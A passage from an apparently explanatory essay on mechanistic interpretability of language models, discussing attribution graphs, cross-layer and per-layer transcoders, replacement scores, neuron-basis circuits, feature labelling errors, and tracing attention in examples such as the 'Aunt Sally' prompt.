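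The authors found no counterpart to these verb features in the CLT graph, where the later features connected mainly to features in the first two layers. The CLT graph therefore suggests that the model simply memorised the sentence, while the PLT graph suggests that it relied heavily on general knowledge of grammar. The successful intervention favours the second explanation, but nobody knows the model's true circuit, and the authors treat their evidence as preliminary.

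Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs don't recover this structure. They contain features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Such a graph can account for the answer to one sum without describing the general method, and its score would be the same whether or not a general method existed.

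### When leaving out steps helps

A graph can be shortened without losing any faithfulness that matters. If seven layers strengthen the same Copenhagen signal, showing seven separate features makes the graph harder to read without adding insight. Ameisen and colleagues value cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for merging such repeated features.

But their own example shows how hard it can be to separate repetition from computation. In the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the model, the CLT has removed a real part of the computation along with the repetition.

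Blocking what one layer passes to the next can show whether the layers only repeat a signal. If they do, each contributes separately and the behaviour should largely survive. The behaviour should break if a later layer transforms something an earlier layer computed. It breaks in the toy model, so the second layer does more than repeat the first.

Changing the training penalty might also help. If the penalty summed the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers, the penalty for a feature that writes to nine layers would be 9 instead of 3, the same as for nine features that each write to one layer. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Either change would probably lengthen paths and could lower the replacement score, even if the graphs became more faithful.

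### A perfect score from neurons

A graph with every MLP neuron as a node scores 1 without a trained dictionary, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant. But Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 for every token. A 20-token prompt would give a graph with more than nine million neuron nodes, compared with about 1,760 feature nodes for Anthropic's 18-layer model.

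The score therefore means little without the number of active nodes and some measure of how well people can interpret them. To compare their dictionaries with neurons on this basis, Ameisen and colleagues ignored neurons below an activation threshold. They chose the threshold so that the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries. Both CLTs and PLTs did substantially better than these neurons.

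*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes neurons look more promising. The team studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether the model follows "The parents" with "are" or "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the difference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features needed to be about as large to do the same.

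Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. That method treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers on each input, so the graphs' edges are approximate even though the graphs have no error nodes.

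These results don't contradict the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues. The difference between "are" and "is" leaves out everything that raises both verbs equally, so preserving it takes fewer neurons than preserving the whole prediction would. These results also come from sentences that followed four simple templates, and from a comparison with sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes a broader case for neurons. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how one counts weak activations and related meanings. He also warns against optimising a single "cleanliness" score.

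Even if the neurons were interpretable, there could be too many for a readable graph. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire, the AI company where Cammarata works, found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raises the loss by only 2.9%. If the same proportion held for Llama 3.1 8B, about 36,700 neurons per token would remain. These would still need to be pruned to the few that matter for a particular output, and the pruned neurons would count as errors in the score.

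### Do people understand the features?

Neither score tests whether people have labelled the features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes even with addition, where they could later check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had looked only at example passages when they labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit the passages, but they describe different steps in the computation. Labels for less clear-cut subjects, such as refusals, are presumably harder to get right.

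Interpretability methods can also produce convincing labels when there is nothing to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses showed a dead salmon apparently responding to social scenes. They argue that researchers should test explanations against explicit alternatives.

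One such test for attribution graphs would be to train a transcoder on a copy of the model with random weights and calculate the same scores. If the random copy scored 0.5 and the real model 0.6, the real model's score would mostly reflect how easy MLPs are to approximate, rather than what the model had learned.

Researchers can also score the labels themselves. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups the neurons in a graph and has a language model describe each group. A second model receives only the description and predicts which input tokens affect the group and which output tokens the group promotes. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured values.

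On questions about state capitals, automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while human descriptions averaged 0.78 and 0.65. High replacement and description scores together would be better evidence of understanding than either alone, though a description can predict behaviour well on one set of prompts and fail on others.

### Why the model looked back at "Sally"

Some graphs have no unexplained nodes on the main path and still miss the interesting step. One prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for the first "Sally" have direct edges to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote the word. The graph attributes the second "Sally" to the first, which is true but doesn't explain why the model chose that word.

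The missing step is in the attention patterns. Earlier research found that models complete repeated text with induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. Here the current word is "Aunt", so the head attends to the word after the previous "Aunt", which is "Sally". The graph freezes this attention pattern and uses it to carry "Sally" forward, but doesn't show how the model selected that position. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

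Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. Suppose the model is asked when the Second World War ended, and it answers "B", the option for 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Neither score reflects such omissions, because frozen attention has no error node.

### Tracing the attention patterns

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend attribution graphs to explain where heads look. Before normalization across positions, a head's attention score depends on two residual stream vectors: $x_q$ at the position that is looking (the query) and $x_k$ at the position it might look at (the key). If each vector is a sum of features, a constant and an error, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

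$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \,\big(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with constants or errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations at the query and key, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors those features write, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights. The authors also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so readers know which heads to examine.

For the "Sally" prompt, the method shows two stages. First, heads at the first "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because features for a first name interact with features for a title before a name. These heads copy the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name to that position. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" because it is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle.

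Researchers tested the second stage by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the attention calculations of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, they found heads that respond to features marking a correct answer. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice.

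The extension explains a head's score for one position, but how much the head attends to that position also depends on the scores of the other positions, and the method doesn't automatically find out why those were lower. It also leaves out the effect of word order, which should matter when a prompt mentions several aunts.

Including attention can make the error problem worse. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder and, separately, adding sparse autoencoders at the attention outputs. In both cases, errors built up across layers and error nodes dominated the graphs. They instead used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which reduced the errors but made edges through the MLPs nonlinear.

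An attention score depends on both a query and a key, and errors can enter at either one. In a simple case where features supply 80% of the relevant signal at each, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score.

Others are working on the same problem. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trains separate transcoders for GPT-2's queries and keys, its attention values and its MLPs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few interpretable directions along which queries and keys match.

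### Should researchers optimise the scores?

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to guide development and flag difficult prompts, but don't treat them as targets. Both uses are reasonable even if a high score proves little, because a low score is still a good reason to distrust a graph.

Optimising a score is riskier because there are many ways to raise it without learning more about the model. A dictionary could activate more features, contain pairs of features that cancel, or skip intermediate steps. In the toy model, the training penalty favoured the shortcut even though nobody had optimised the replacement score. Rewarding the score directly would favour the shortcut even more whenever the omitted steps contained errors.

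Selecting dictionaries by their scores creates a weaker form of the same pressure. Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement score to choose between designs, and stopped pursuing fine-tuning on the model's predictions after it lowered the score. That was sensible if the aim was to reduce the role of error nodes, but interventions would be needed to test whether the fine-tuned features were more faithful to the model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training dictionaries directly for mechanistic faithfulness.

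In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour.
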